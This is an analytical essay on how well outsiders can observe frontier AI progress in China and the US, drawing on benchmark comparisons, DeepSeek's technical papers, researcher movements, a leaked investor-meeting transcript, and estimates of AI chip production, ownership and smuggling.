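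The most important difference between tests is whether developers could prepare for them. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. On a public science benchmark, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On CAISI's unpublished programming test, they scored 44% and 60%.

CAISI uses a method from educational testing to combine its results. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On its scale, a lead of 200 points triples a model's odds of solving any given task. V4 Pro is roughly equal to Opus 4.6 by DeepSeek's figures, but CAISI scored V4 Pro at 800 and Opus at 999, so Opus had about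 three times the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so it would succeed about 93% of the time on a task where V4 Pro had an even chance.

CAISI has an interest in the answer. When it published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, its parent agency, NIST, quoted the Secretary of Commerce as saying that "American AI dominates". But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and other researchers have found the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The difference could arise because answers leaked or because developers tune their models for familiar tests. Either way, a government that wants to know how a rival's model will handle new work should rely on the estimate from private tests.

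The Rhodium Group report seems to disagree with other assessments because it rates China and a group of American-aligned countries "at parity" in AI models. But Goujon and colleagues also count how widely people use the models, and Chinese developers accounted for 41% of downloads from the main open-model website in 2025, against 31% for American developers. On performance alone, the report finds Chinese models three to fourteen months behind, so the heading by itself gives the wrong idea of what China can build.

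All these estimates compare released models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and this applies on both sides. The estimates are still good enough to rule out some fears. A Chinese laboratory could be hiding a model that leads the world, but its released models give no sign of one.

### Scores learned from a rival

A model's good score can also come partly from a competitor's work. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model (January 2025) shows how much this can help. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and it scored 47.0% on a mathematics competition for American high-school students. When they instead trained the same model on examples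 generated by R1, it scored 72.6%.

In that experiment, DeepSeek used its own model as the teacher. American companies say that Chinese developers also use American models as teachers without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The number of exchanges does not measure how much the resulting models improved. Goujon and colleagues conclude that it will remain hard to say how much of China's progress depends on American inputs unless more is known about who is distilling American models and who is using American chips.

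Distillation matters more for forecasts than for judging present danger. A distilled model that can break into a computer network is as dangerous as one that gained the ability another way, but its score overstates what its developer could do alone. A developer that relies on another developer's model as a teacher can stay close behind the leader without being able to overtake it, and its progress might slow if the teacher model's owner found a way to cut off access. If distillation explains much of the trend in Chinese models' scores, it would therefore be a mistake to project that trend past the American frontier.

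Distillation also gives the victim some evidence. Anthropic can read the questions from the fraudulent accounts and see which skills its rivals were trying to acquire, information that satellites could not provide.

### DeepSeek and the evidence nobody used

Before DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025, the company had already published most of what they needed to anticipate it. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* appeared in late December 2024, along with the weights of V3, the model on which it built R1. The paper gives V3's size (671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active), its training data (14.8 trillion tokens) and its hardware (2,048 Nvidia H800 chips). The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower connections between chips to comply with American export rules. The paper also claims that V3 performs comparably to leading closed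 models, which anyone with enough hardware could check.

The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" puts the cost of training at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million hours of chip time multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. An outsider can test whether the hours are plausible. Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the 6ND rule, so each chip must have averaged about 330 trillion a second. That is a third of an H800's rated speed at the usual 16-bit precision, which is ordinary for a large training run. The check is only partial, because the operation count depends on the number of training tokens, which is DeepSeek's own claim.

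The $5.6 million figure covers much less than many people assumed. According to the paper, it excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, and it treats the chips as rented, although DeepSeek had its own cluster. The extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000, isn't included either. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, nearly 300 times the $5.6 million. The two numbers don't conflict, because the SemiAnalysis estimate covers hardware for all of the company's work.

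Some specialists understood the paper at once. On December 26, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, publicly remarked on how small the budget was for a model of this quality. Financial markets reacted a month later, after DeepSeek released R1 on January 20 and its free app became popular in the United States. On January 27, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Many commentators compared the cost of one training run with American companies' total spending, which made DeepSeek look far more efficient than it was.

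Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was roughly in line with the trend. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given capability was falling about fourfold a year and that V3 performed close to American models seven to ten months older. As a competitor, he had a reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but outsiders can check his argument against public data. Meta reported using 30.8 million hours of H100 time to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. That is 11 times as many hours as V3 needed five months later, a larger reduction than the trend alone would give. DeepSeek had described much of the design behind that reduction in its May 2024 paper on an earlier model, V2.

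So the case is weaker evidence for the opacity thesis than it first appears. A development is observable if a competent analyst could judge it from the available evidence, even if nobody does the work or the people in charge don't listen. V3 was observable by the end of December, but officials do not seem to have absorbed it until late January. Its importance is easier to see in hindsight, since plenty of papers announce impressive models and most of them don't matter. But the weights were available to download, and a government agency could have tested them within days.

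Even R1's skill at reasoning followed earlier public signs. DeepSeek had published the learning algorithm behind it in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024. In November it released a preview, R1-Lite-Preview, and reported scores close to those of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, on difficult mathematics problems. The V3 paper also says that DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to help train V3. DeepSeek withheld only the full recipe and the weights until January.

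Those who argue that AI development is opaque still have one good point. The security dilemma depends more on what leaders believe than on what technical papers contain, so published evidence cannot prevent a panic if no one reads it.

### Fewer papers

DeepSeek's openness is now unusual among frontier developers. In 2020, OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gave GPT-3's size (175 billion parameters), the mix of text it was trained on and the compute used. It also described a bug that had left some test questions in the training data. Three years later, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. American companies have since published long documents about how their best models behave in tests, but little about how they made those models.

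Chinese developers also have reasons to withhold their models' weights. Goujon and colleagues point out that open releases earn little money directly, and that some companies already require large commercial users to negotiate license terms. Beijing may become less willing to let companies give away powerful models. Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026, said it rivals the best American models, and did not release its weights. Foreign analysts can test such a model only through Alibaba's own service, so they cannot count its parameters, retrain it or keep their test questions from Alibaba.

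Some developers still release weights. Amazon released those of its Ergo model on December 1, 2026, and Mozilla notes that the US government debated a ban on open models and decided against it. But releasing weights is a business decision that a developer can reverse with its next model. Premise 3 of the case for observability, that developers have their own reasons to publish, holds better for scores and products than for methods and weights.

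### When silence is evidence

Observers can sometimes learn something when publication stops. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and a colleague, Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium atoms can split spontaneously. Early in 1942 Flyorov, then an air force lieutenant stationed near Voronezh, went to the university library there to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response in the journals and almost nothing new on nuclear fission. The leading Western fission physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. Flyorov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

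Flyorov was right. American physicists had begun withholding papers on fission in 1940, at first voluntarily, to keep them from Germany. Besides the letter, Stalin had a warning from Soviet spies in Britain, who had reported on bomb research in the autumn of 1941.

Flyorov's inference was strong because the physicists were very unlikely to fall silent without a secret program. Suppose he had thought such a program 20% likely beforehand, and had expected silence 90% of the time with a program and 5% of the time without one. The silence should then have raised his estimate to about 82%. Many physicists had also left their laboratories for radar and other war work. If that made silence 30% likely even without a program, his estimate should have risen only to 43%. Flyorov could partly discount this explanation, because fission was an exciting new subject and so many of its leading researchers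 had gone quiet about it at the same time.

An AI company that keeps its methods secret provides much weaker evidence. If 95% of companies with a secret military project would do this, and 90% of companies without one would too, then secrecy should raise an observer's estimate of the chance that a company has such a project from 20% to only 21%. Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of Qwen4-Max is an example of ordinary secrecy. The company had also withheld the weights of earlier Max models, and it has an obvious commercial reason to make customers pay for its best product.

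A break in an established habit would be more informative, especially if competition could not easily explain it. An analyst should take notice if several laboratories that had regularly published on one training method all stopped in the same few months, while still publishing on everything else and with no new product to protect. Even then, the laboratories might just have found that the method was valuable. And a government that knew Flyorov's story could tell its researchers to keep publishing harmless papers on the subject.

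Readers can also learn almost nothing about progress from an absence of published papers. When Flyorov wrote to Stalin, the Americans had not yet built a working reactor, and no one could have discovered that from the journals in Voronezh.

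## What can be learned from researchers' moves and from insiders?

From 1943, many of the American physicists who had stopped publishing on fission lived at Los Alamos, New Mexico. An observer who had followed their changes of address could have guessed that something important was going on there. AI researchers are easier to follow because they sign papers, keep public career profiles and announce new jobs online. Some of them also talk to reporters.

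### What a staff list shows

Companies that hide their methods often still name their researchers, who want the credit. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 disclosed little about how the model was built, but it listed staff by the part of the project they had worked on. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) shows that DeepSeek's papers do something similar. The V2 paper of May 2024 credited 105 people with research and engineering, and the V3 paper, seven months later, credited 148. The numbers for data annotation and business staff hardly changed. A rival could infer that DeepSeek's research team had grown by about 40%, although the company may only have started crediting a larger share of the team.

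Contributors' names can also provide clues about what a laboratory will do next. DeepSeek's programming model of June 2024 had 39 contributors, four of whom were marked as "core" in the paper. All four were also core contributors to R1, released seven months later. An analyst tracking those four would have been watching the right people, although that is much easier to see in hindsight.

Job advertisements give earlier but weaker evidence than actual hires. A company that advertises for engineers who can program Huawei chips may be about to change its hardware, and one that wants electrical engineers in a remote town may be building a data center there. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (June 2026) reported that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department. But announcing such plans costs almost nothing, and a company can do it to impress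 investors. Actual hires are closer to an index in Jervis's sense, because the company has to pay them.

An observer can learn very little from a single move. A researcher who leaves a company for a military laboratory may be joining a weapons project, or may just want a steadier job. Personal reasons are a less likely explanation when ten specialists in one narrow field all move to the same city within a year. Absences from conferences are also ambiguous, because a missing speaker may have joined a secret project, fallen ill or failed to get a visa. The organizers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, added a second site in Mexico City in 2025 partly because of visa problems.

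### Where DeepSeek's researchers came from

To find out where DeepSeek's researchers had trained, Zegart and Johnston looked up the 223 people named on its first five main papers, published from January 2024 to early 2025. They used OpenAlex, a free catalog that links researchers to their publications and institutions. It had profiles for 211 of them and institutions for 201. Of those 201, 111 (55%) had been affiliated only with Chinese institutions, while 49 (24%) had been affiliated with an American one at some point, most of them for only a year. Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now train frontier researchers at home, and that American export controls on chips cannot change this.

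The study's weak point is how it matches names. Many Chinese researchers have identical names in Latin letters, so a catalog can easily merge several people into one. The study's list of American institutions includes Pfizer, Amgen, a cancer center and a children's hospital, which are unlikely employers for people who build language models. It also lists Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, among those who moved repeatedly between China and the United States. Yet according to a profile in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang "has always maintained a local background" and studied at Zhejiang University. If the study is wrong about the company's founder, it is probably wrong about others too.

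Merged profiles would make DeepSeek's staff look more experienced and better traveled than they are. The study argues that they were "not so green after all", with an average of 61 publications each, which is surprisingly high for a group that includes data annotators and business staff. In 2024 Liang said the V2 team was mostly recent graduates and doctoral interns, and that none had come back from overseas. But 31 people worked on all five papers, including V2, and the study found foreign affiliations for 14 of the 28 whose institutions it could trace. Liang was telling a patriotic story and may have exaggerated, so the truth is probably somewhere between his account and the study's.

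The main finding holds up better, because confusing a homegrown researcher with a namesake abroad makes the researcher look like a returnee, and correcting such mistakes would raise the 55%. However, OpenAlex also misses anyone who studied abroad without publishing, and correcting that would lower it.

The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update added the papers on V3.2 and V4. The pool grew to 356 authors, and 145 of the 271 with known affiliations (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. That percentage is close to the earlier result, but the share of authors with missing data had risen from 10% to 24%. Depending on where those people worked, the true figure could be from 41% to 65%, compared with 50% to 60% in the first study.

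Counts for the whole field have a different bias. The think tank MacroPolo found that 47% of the top tier of authors at NeurIPS in 2022 had a first degree from China, but only 28% worked there, while 42% worked in the United States. The Economist warns that such counts may not represent the field. Chinese academics often need conference papers to be promoted, whereas leading researchers in America increasingly work for secretive companies. Conference counts can therefore make America look weaker than it is. They also don't show how much American companies rely on Chinese talent. According to a leaked list, half the researchers at Meta's "superintelligence lab" were from China when the company staffed it in 2025.

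### Methods travel with people

A researcher's move between companies reveals what the new employer is planning and also brings it knowledge from the old one. Downloaded weights do not show which experiments failed, but a researcher who ran them knows, and can save the new employer months of work and a lot of computing. Trade secret law forbids taking documents, but it is hard to enforce when the information is in someone's memory. California also refuses to enforce most agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor, so people move freely between the big American laboratories.

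A single researcher can matter a great deal. Multi-head latent attention, a technique that sharply cuts the memory a model needs while it answers, grew out of one young DeepSeek researcher's own interest, according to Liang. A team at the company then spent months making it work. DeepSeek published the technique, but a rival that had hired the researcher early could have had it sooner. DeepSeek seems well aware of the danger of losing staff to rivals. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* that the company's firmest condition for investors was that they not poach its staff.

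The Hoover update describes researchers with American experience, most of whom are now in China, as "carrying methods and credentials" from the American research system. The methods they learned at universities were mostly public, so their moves probably matter less than moves between companies with secrets. Both kinds of move make a rival's past models a poorer guide to its next one. An observer who sees a strong team join a weaker laboratory should expect that laboratory to improve, but should not assume the old employer has lost as much, because it keeps the code, the records and most of the staff.

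### China's travel restrictions

Beijing has made its AI researchers harder to follow. In March 2025, soon after R1 became famous, DeepSeek staff began handing in their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Around the same time, Chinese authorities warned leading AI entrepreneurs against visiting the United States. The authorities feared that researchers might leak technical information, that American companies might acquire Chinese technology, or that the US government might detain executives for leverage. By May 2026, people doing strategically important AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad, according to Nusca (2026), *China restricts travel for top AI talent*. Investment rules that took effect on July 1 also restrict sending technical staff overseas, according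 to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

As a result, foreigners have fewer chances to talk to Chinese researchers at conferences, where people often mention what they are working on before they publish it, and foreign intelligence services have fewer chances to recruit them. Absences also become less informative. If a well-known DeepSeek researcher had skipped every foreign conference in 2024, an analyst might have wondered why. Now the travel rules would explain the absence, whether or not the researcher had joined a secret project.

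The restrictions are a sign that the Chinese government considers these companies strategically important. But it started restricting DeepSeek after R1 had already made the company famous, so foreign governments learned little new from them. They would learn more if Beijing took the passports of staff at an obscure company. Even that would not show that the company did military work, because all three of the reported fears would also apply to a company that only had valuable commercial secrets.

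### The DeepSeek transcript

Insiders can reveal information that author lists don't contain. On May 20, 2026, Liang spoke privately to potential investors for almost four hours. Two months later, a 42-page transcript spread across Chinese social media. It was transcribed by machine and tidied up by AI software. It does not identify the speakers, and it carries a warning that names and numbers may be wrong.

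Liang's remarks about hardware were unusually specific. According to extracts published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), DeepSeek has computing capacity equal to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips. It is 12 to 18 months behind and is trying to catch up using one-twentieth of the American level of computing. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* adds that Huawei had allocated the company 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips. Liang reportedly said that bigger Chinese companies needed these more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

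The estimate of the gap is much larger than the public estimates for V4 Pro, which was released a month before the meeting. That model was two months behind by DeepSeek's own scores and eight months behind by CAISI's tests. Liang may have known of weaknesses that the tests missed, but he was also asking investors to pay for more chips, so he had a reason to stress how far behind the company was without them.

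Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, tested the claims against technical papers, supply data and engineering estimates. Liang had reportedly equated the 16,000 Huawei chips with about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer B-series chips. Cunningham found this four-to-one ratio reasonable for running finished models, where an Nvidia GB300 delivers about three times the output of Huawei's Ascend 950DT. For training frontier models, the ratio is closer to eight or ten to one.

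Cunningham also compared the chips' capacity with DeepSeek's workload. If all 16,000 ran V4 Pro, they could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day. DeepSeek's estimated revenue and its prices imply demand of roughly 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. The Huawei chips could therefore plausibly handle much of the company's customer traffic, and more if they ran the smaller V4 Flash. None of this shows that DeepSeek used them for V4's initial training, which matters most for judging whether China still depends on Nvidia.

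Other human sources support the remark about noncompliant chips. In December 2025, The Information, citing six people with knowledge of the matter, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Nvidia called such smuggling far-fetched.

### Real leak or planted one?

A government that wanted to mislead a rival could forge such a transcript or change a few figures in a real one. The style doesn't prove that a transcript is authentic. 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* ("This 42-page PDF really is very 'Liang Wenfeng'"), points out that text matching a person's public image is easy to imitate and easy to believe. Technical plausibility is only slightly better evidence, because a competent forger can read the same supply data and papers as the person checking.

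The document's history is more helpful. Liu had described the four-hour meeting in June, a month before the transcript spread. An institutional investor in DeepSeek then confirmed to a Chinese newspaper that the meeting took place and called the contents credible, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026). The outlet behind Liu's report also published 52 remarks it had collected from several people, in elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么* (2026). Some closely match the transcript, such as a story about staff cheering in the company chat when DeepSeek cut a price to a quarter. But this article appeared on the night the transcript began to spread, so the remarks and the transcript may not be independent.

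DeepSeek's reaction also suggests that the leak was real. The company did not confirm the transcript, but people familiar with the matter told Fan and Li (2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*) that it had suspended a funding round worth at least 10 billion yuan, partly because Liang was frustrated by the reports. If the transcript had been forged, the company would more likely have denied it and gone ahead with the round.

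An observer should also ask who would gain from planting it. A Chinese agency that wanted Americans to relax might well invent a lag of 12 to 18 months, but it would be unlikely to add that DeepSeek can get banned chips, because that invites Washington to tighten its controls. An investor with a grudge is a more likely source, and ChinaTalk asks who in the audience had a reason to undermine Liang.

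This evidence makes the transcript very probably genuine, but it could still contain false statements, because Liang was making a pitch and the software may have misheard a number. The best confirmation would be a detail that no outsider could have known in July and that later evidence, such as a record of Huawei's deliveries, confirms.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that whistleblower programs and interviews are "likely to be effective", have strong precedent and can verify many kinds of claim, including claims about models, development practices and chip production. These sources are valuable because an engineer, for example, can explain the purpose of a data center that a satellite can only photograph. But Scher and Thiergart base their judgment on a literature review and talks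 with experts, and they assume that governments are strongly committed to an agreement.

Without such an agreement, a rival has to rely on whoever comes forward, and one false source can do great harm. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball told German intelligence about trucks that produced biological weapons. The account was detailed, and Curveball had worked at the site it described. The US government used the account to argue for war, although American officials had barely been able to question Curveball themselves. Satellite images showed a wall blocking the route the trucks were supposed to take, but analysts explained it away. In 2011 Curveball admitted making the story up.

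Honest insiders also need protection. California's SB 53 shields some AI company employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but it would not protect one who told the Chinese government. A Chinese engineer who told Americans about a secret project could face prosecution for espionage. A treaty could give inspectors the right to interview staff, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. But under that convention, representatives of the inspected state attend the interviews, so an engineer who knew about a violation would probably keep quiet.

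## How well can AI chips be counted?

According to the leaked transcript, DeepSeek had about 20,000 Nvidia chips, a number outsiders could hardly have worked out on their own. They can better estimate the totals for the world and for the big American companies, because very few firms make advanced AI chips and most of them publish accounts.

### A short supply chain

An AI chip combines logic, which does the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stores data and feeds it to the logic quickly. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design their own chips but do not manufacture them. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), nearly all designers use one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The most advanced logic requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung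 and Micron, make most of the HBM. TSMC then joins the memory to the logic, a step called advanced packaging. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that TSMC has no competitor at a comparable scale in this step.

A government therefore could not secretly make a million of the best chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert factory for such chips infeasible today, and probably for some years, because it would be too large and complex. China is a partial exception because it has its own logic manufacturer, SMIC, and memory maker, CXMT, but both are behind the leaders.

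The short supply chain also lets analysts check their chip counts. Epoch AI counts chips mainly from their designers' sales, but it separately estimates how many wafers TSMC produces and how much HBM the memory makers supply. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes this as a cross-check on the sales estimates. If the sales figures implied more chips than the memory supply could support, at least one estimate would be wrong.

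### From revenue to chips

Nvidia sells about half of the world's AI chips by number, but does not regularly publish how many of each model it ships. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales starts with the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter from computing products for data centers, which came to $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025. Epoch AI's analysts subtract a few percent for software and cloud services. They split the rest among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and divide each model's revenue by its average price.

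In one quarter in early 2025, for example, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of the H20, a weakened chip it designed for China. At an average price of $11,400, that is about 400,000 chips. An H20 does about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100, so these chips are equivalent to about 60,000 H100s. The revenue is well established, but Epoch AI thinks the average price could have been anywhere from $10,000 to $13,000, which would mean between 350,000 and 460,000 chips.

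In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Outsiders could test Epoch AI's model against these figures. It estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15% too low. The Hopper result is the weaker test because Epoch AI had already raised its assumed prices after finding that its count exceeded Nvidia's.

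Errors are larger for chips that a company designs for its own data centers, because these chips have no public sales or market price. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records two large corrections. In January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's chips, called TPUs, by 36% after experts commented on its assumptions. In March, it cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million because Amazon had disclosed the number. Epoch AI's estimates needed these corrections even though both companies are American and publish detailed accounts.

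### From chips to owners

Analysts combine several kinds of evidence to work out who bought the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership starts with Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-center revenue. Financial analysts estimate each customer's share, such as about 21% of the total for Microsoft and 11% for Meta. Epoch AI then compares these shares with what each company says it spends on buildings and equipment. It raised Meta's share for 2025 to about 13%, because an 11% share would have meant that Nvidia was getting a shrinking part of Meta's budget while Meta was building rapidly.

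Some owners disclose much more. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, stated in a securities filing that it had 250,000 of them at the end of 2024, running on 360 megawatts. For 2025 it disclosed only its power capacity, so Epoch AI used that to estimate how many chips it had. At typical rental prices, those chips should have earned CoreWeave about $4.9 billion that year, close to its actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

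In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten cited a worldwide total of 20.2 million "frontier AI chips", of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers whom Epoch AI does not break down by company, and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

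This tally counts H100 equivalents (H100e) rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google has about 5 million H100e, roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100e. Epoch AI also estimates that designers had shipped roughly 20 million physical chips by late 2025. The two totals are close only because chips more powerful than an H100 happen to offset the less powerful ones.

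The tally covers sales up to the end of 2025 and is already badly out of date. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, more than the whole world had at the start of the year. That would bring the total to more than 43 million by the end of December, without counting other companies' 2026 shipments. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, double the amount of the quarter before. If analysts can still trace only 78% of the total to named companies, the untraced remainder will have grown from 4.5 million H100e to more than 9 million, even though their methods are no worse.

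Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company. Epoch AI separately estimates how much capacity five leading developers use, but all five are American.

### Smuggled chips

Counting is hardest in China. Federal Reserve (2026) uses Epoch AI's data and treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because the data cover so little of the country's infrastructure. The 1.12 million H100e in the ownership tally are mostly chips Nvidia sold legally (about 400,000 H100e) and Huawei chips (about 710,000). Smaller suppliers bring the total from legal imports and domestic production to roughly 1.2 million. These totals exclude smuggled chips, and the United States has banned sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022.

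Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimated how many chips had arrived through smuggling. A smuggled chip has to leave the legal trade in one place and reach a buyer in another, so Epoch AI estimated the flow at both points.

For the first end, it listed 12 cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had gone missing or been sent to China. These add up to about 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for nine-tenths of that. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Neither case shows that all of the chips reached China. In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors explicitly allege this for only $510 million of the hardware.

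Epoch AI reduces the list's total to allow for false allegations, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters more. Suppose 150,000 H100e of the alleged diversion really happened. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, Epoch AI's central guess, the true total is 600,000. If they detect 80%, it is about 190,000, and if they detect 10%, it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI based its central guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody knows the rate for chip smuggling. Its full simulation gives a median of 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

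At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by what each one sells. It assumes there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, most selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. Reporters could find these dealers fairly easily, because selling banned American chips is legal inside China and the dealers want customers. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

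Epoch AI averages the two simulations to get its final estimate of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total computing capacity. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two methods have different errors. Both use some of the same cases and much of the same journalism, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

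Similarly, the agreement with other estimates is less reassuring than it looks because the estimates aren't independent. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk built on that figure to reach 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI modeled its dealer calculation on the think tank's. All three also depend on which smuggling cases become public. The Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

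Chinese planning documents are another source, but they are easy to misread. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported on investment approvals, tenders and company filings for data centers in China's western deserts, mostly in Xinjiang. The projects planned to use more than 115,000 Nvidia chips that the United States had banned from sale to China. A government would rarely put such plans in official documents if it wanted to hide them, but a developer that wants land, cheap electricity or a subsidy has good reason to promise the best chips before it knows where to get them. It may later buy fewer, use Huawei's instead or abandon the project. In Jervis's terms, the plan is a signal, while a delivery record or a photograph of the installed servers would be much closer to an index. Adding the 115,000 chips to an estimate of smuggling would therefore be a mistake, especially since any that arrived may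 have come through dealers Epoch AI had already counted.

### How many chips does Huawei make?

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differed by a factor of four, even though China's own production should be easier to count. In June, the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, in the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put Huawei's output at 805,000 Ascend chips and called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". Epoch AI estimated about 800,000 but relied heavily on SemiAnalysis, so its estimate is not independent confirmation. Bloomberg and the brokerage firm Bernstein gave figures between 200,000 and 805,000 for Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C.

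Even specialists have confused these numbers. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, December 2025) attributed to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. The September report gives a very similar range, 250,000 to 300,000, but as a forecast for 2026 and only for chips with Chinese-made HBM. McGuire then used 800,000 as a deliberately extreme assumption, "double the highest public estimates", although SemiAnalysis had already published a number slightly above 800,000.

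Engineers who took apart Huawei's Ascend 910C found logic made by TSMC and memory made by Samsung and SK Hynix, despite American rules meant to keep Huawei from getting advanced chips from TSMC. This could explain why the estimates differ. Epoch AI thinks the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. If so, 200,000 could be a reasonable figure for those chips, which are only part of Huawei's output.

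Taking a few chips apart cannot show how many Huawei made, but the supply of parts limits the number. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei got more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC. A 910C needs two dies and the older 910B needs one, so the roughly 1.3 million chips that SemiAnalysis counts for 2024 and 2025 would have needed about 2 million. It also estimates that China had stockpiled enough foreign high-bandwidth memory for 1.6 million 910Cs. Huawei could therefore have made 805,000 chips in 2025 without using any Chinese logic or memory. The parts estimates and the chip count come from the same firm, so their agreement shows that its figures are consistent but not that they are right.

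The origin of the parts matters for forecasting because Huawei cannot replace the stockpile once it is gone. Patel and colleagues predicted that, without smuggling, China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. Epoch AI now expects about 1.5 million in 2026 (880,000 H100e), and *The Wall Street Journal* has reported the same number from Huawei's plans. SemiAnalysis had identified the right bottleneck, and its prediction of how many chips Chinese HBM could support is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000. But Huawei found a way around part of the bottleneck with a new model, the Ascend 950PR, which it seems to have designed around a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity. That model and what was left of the stockpile account for most of the other chips.

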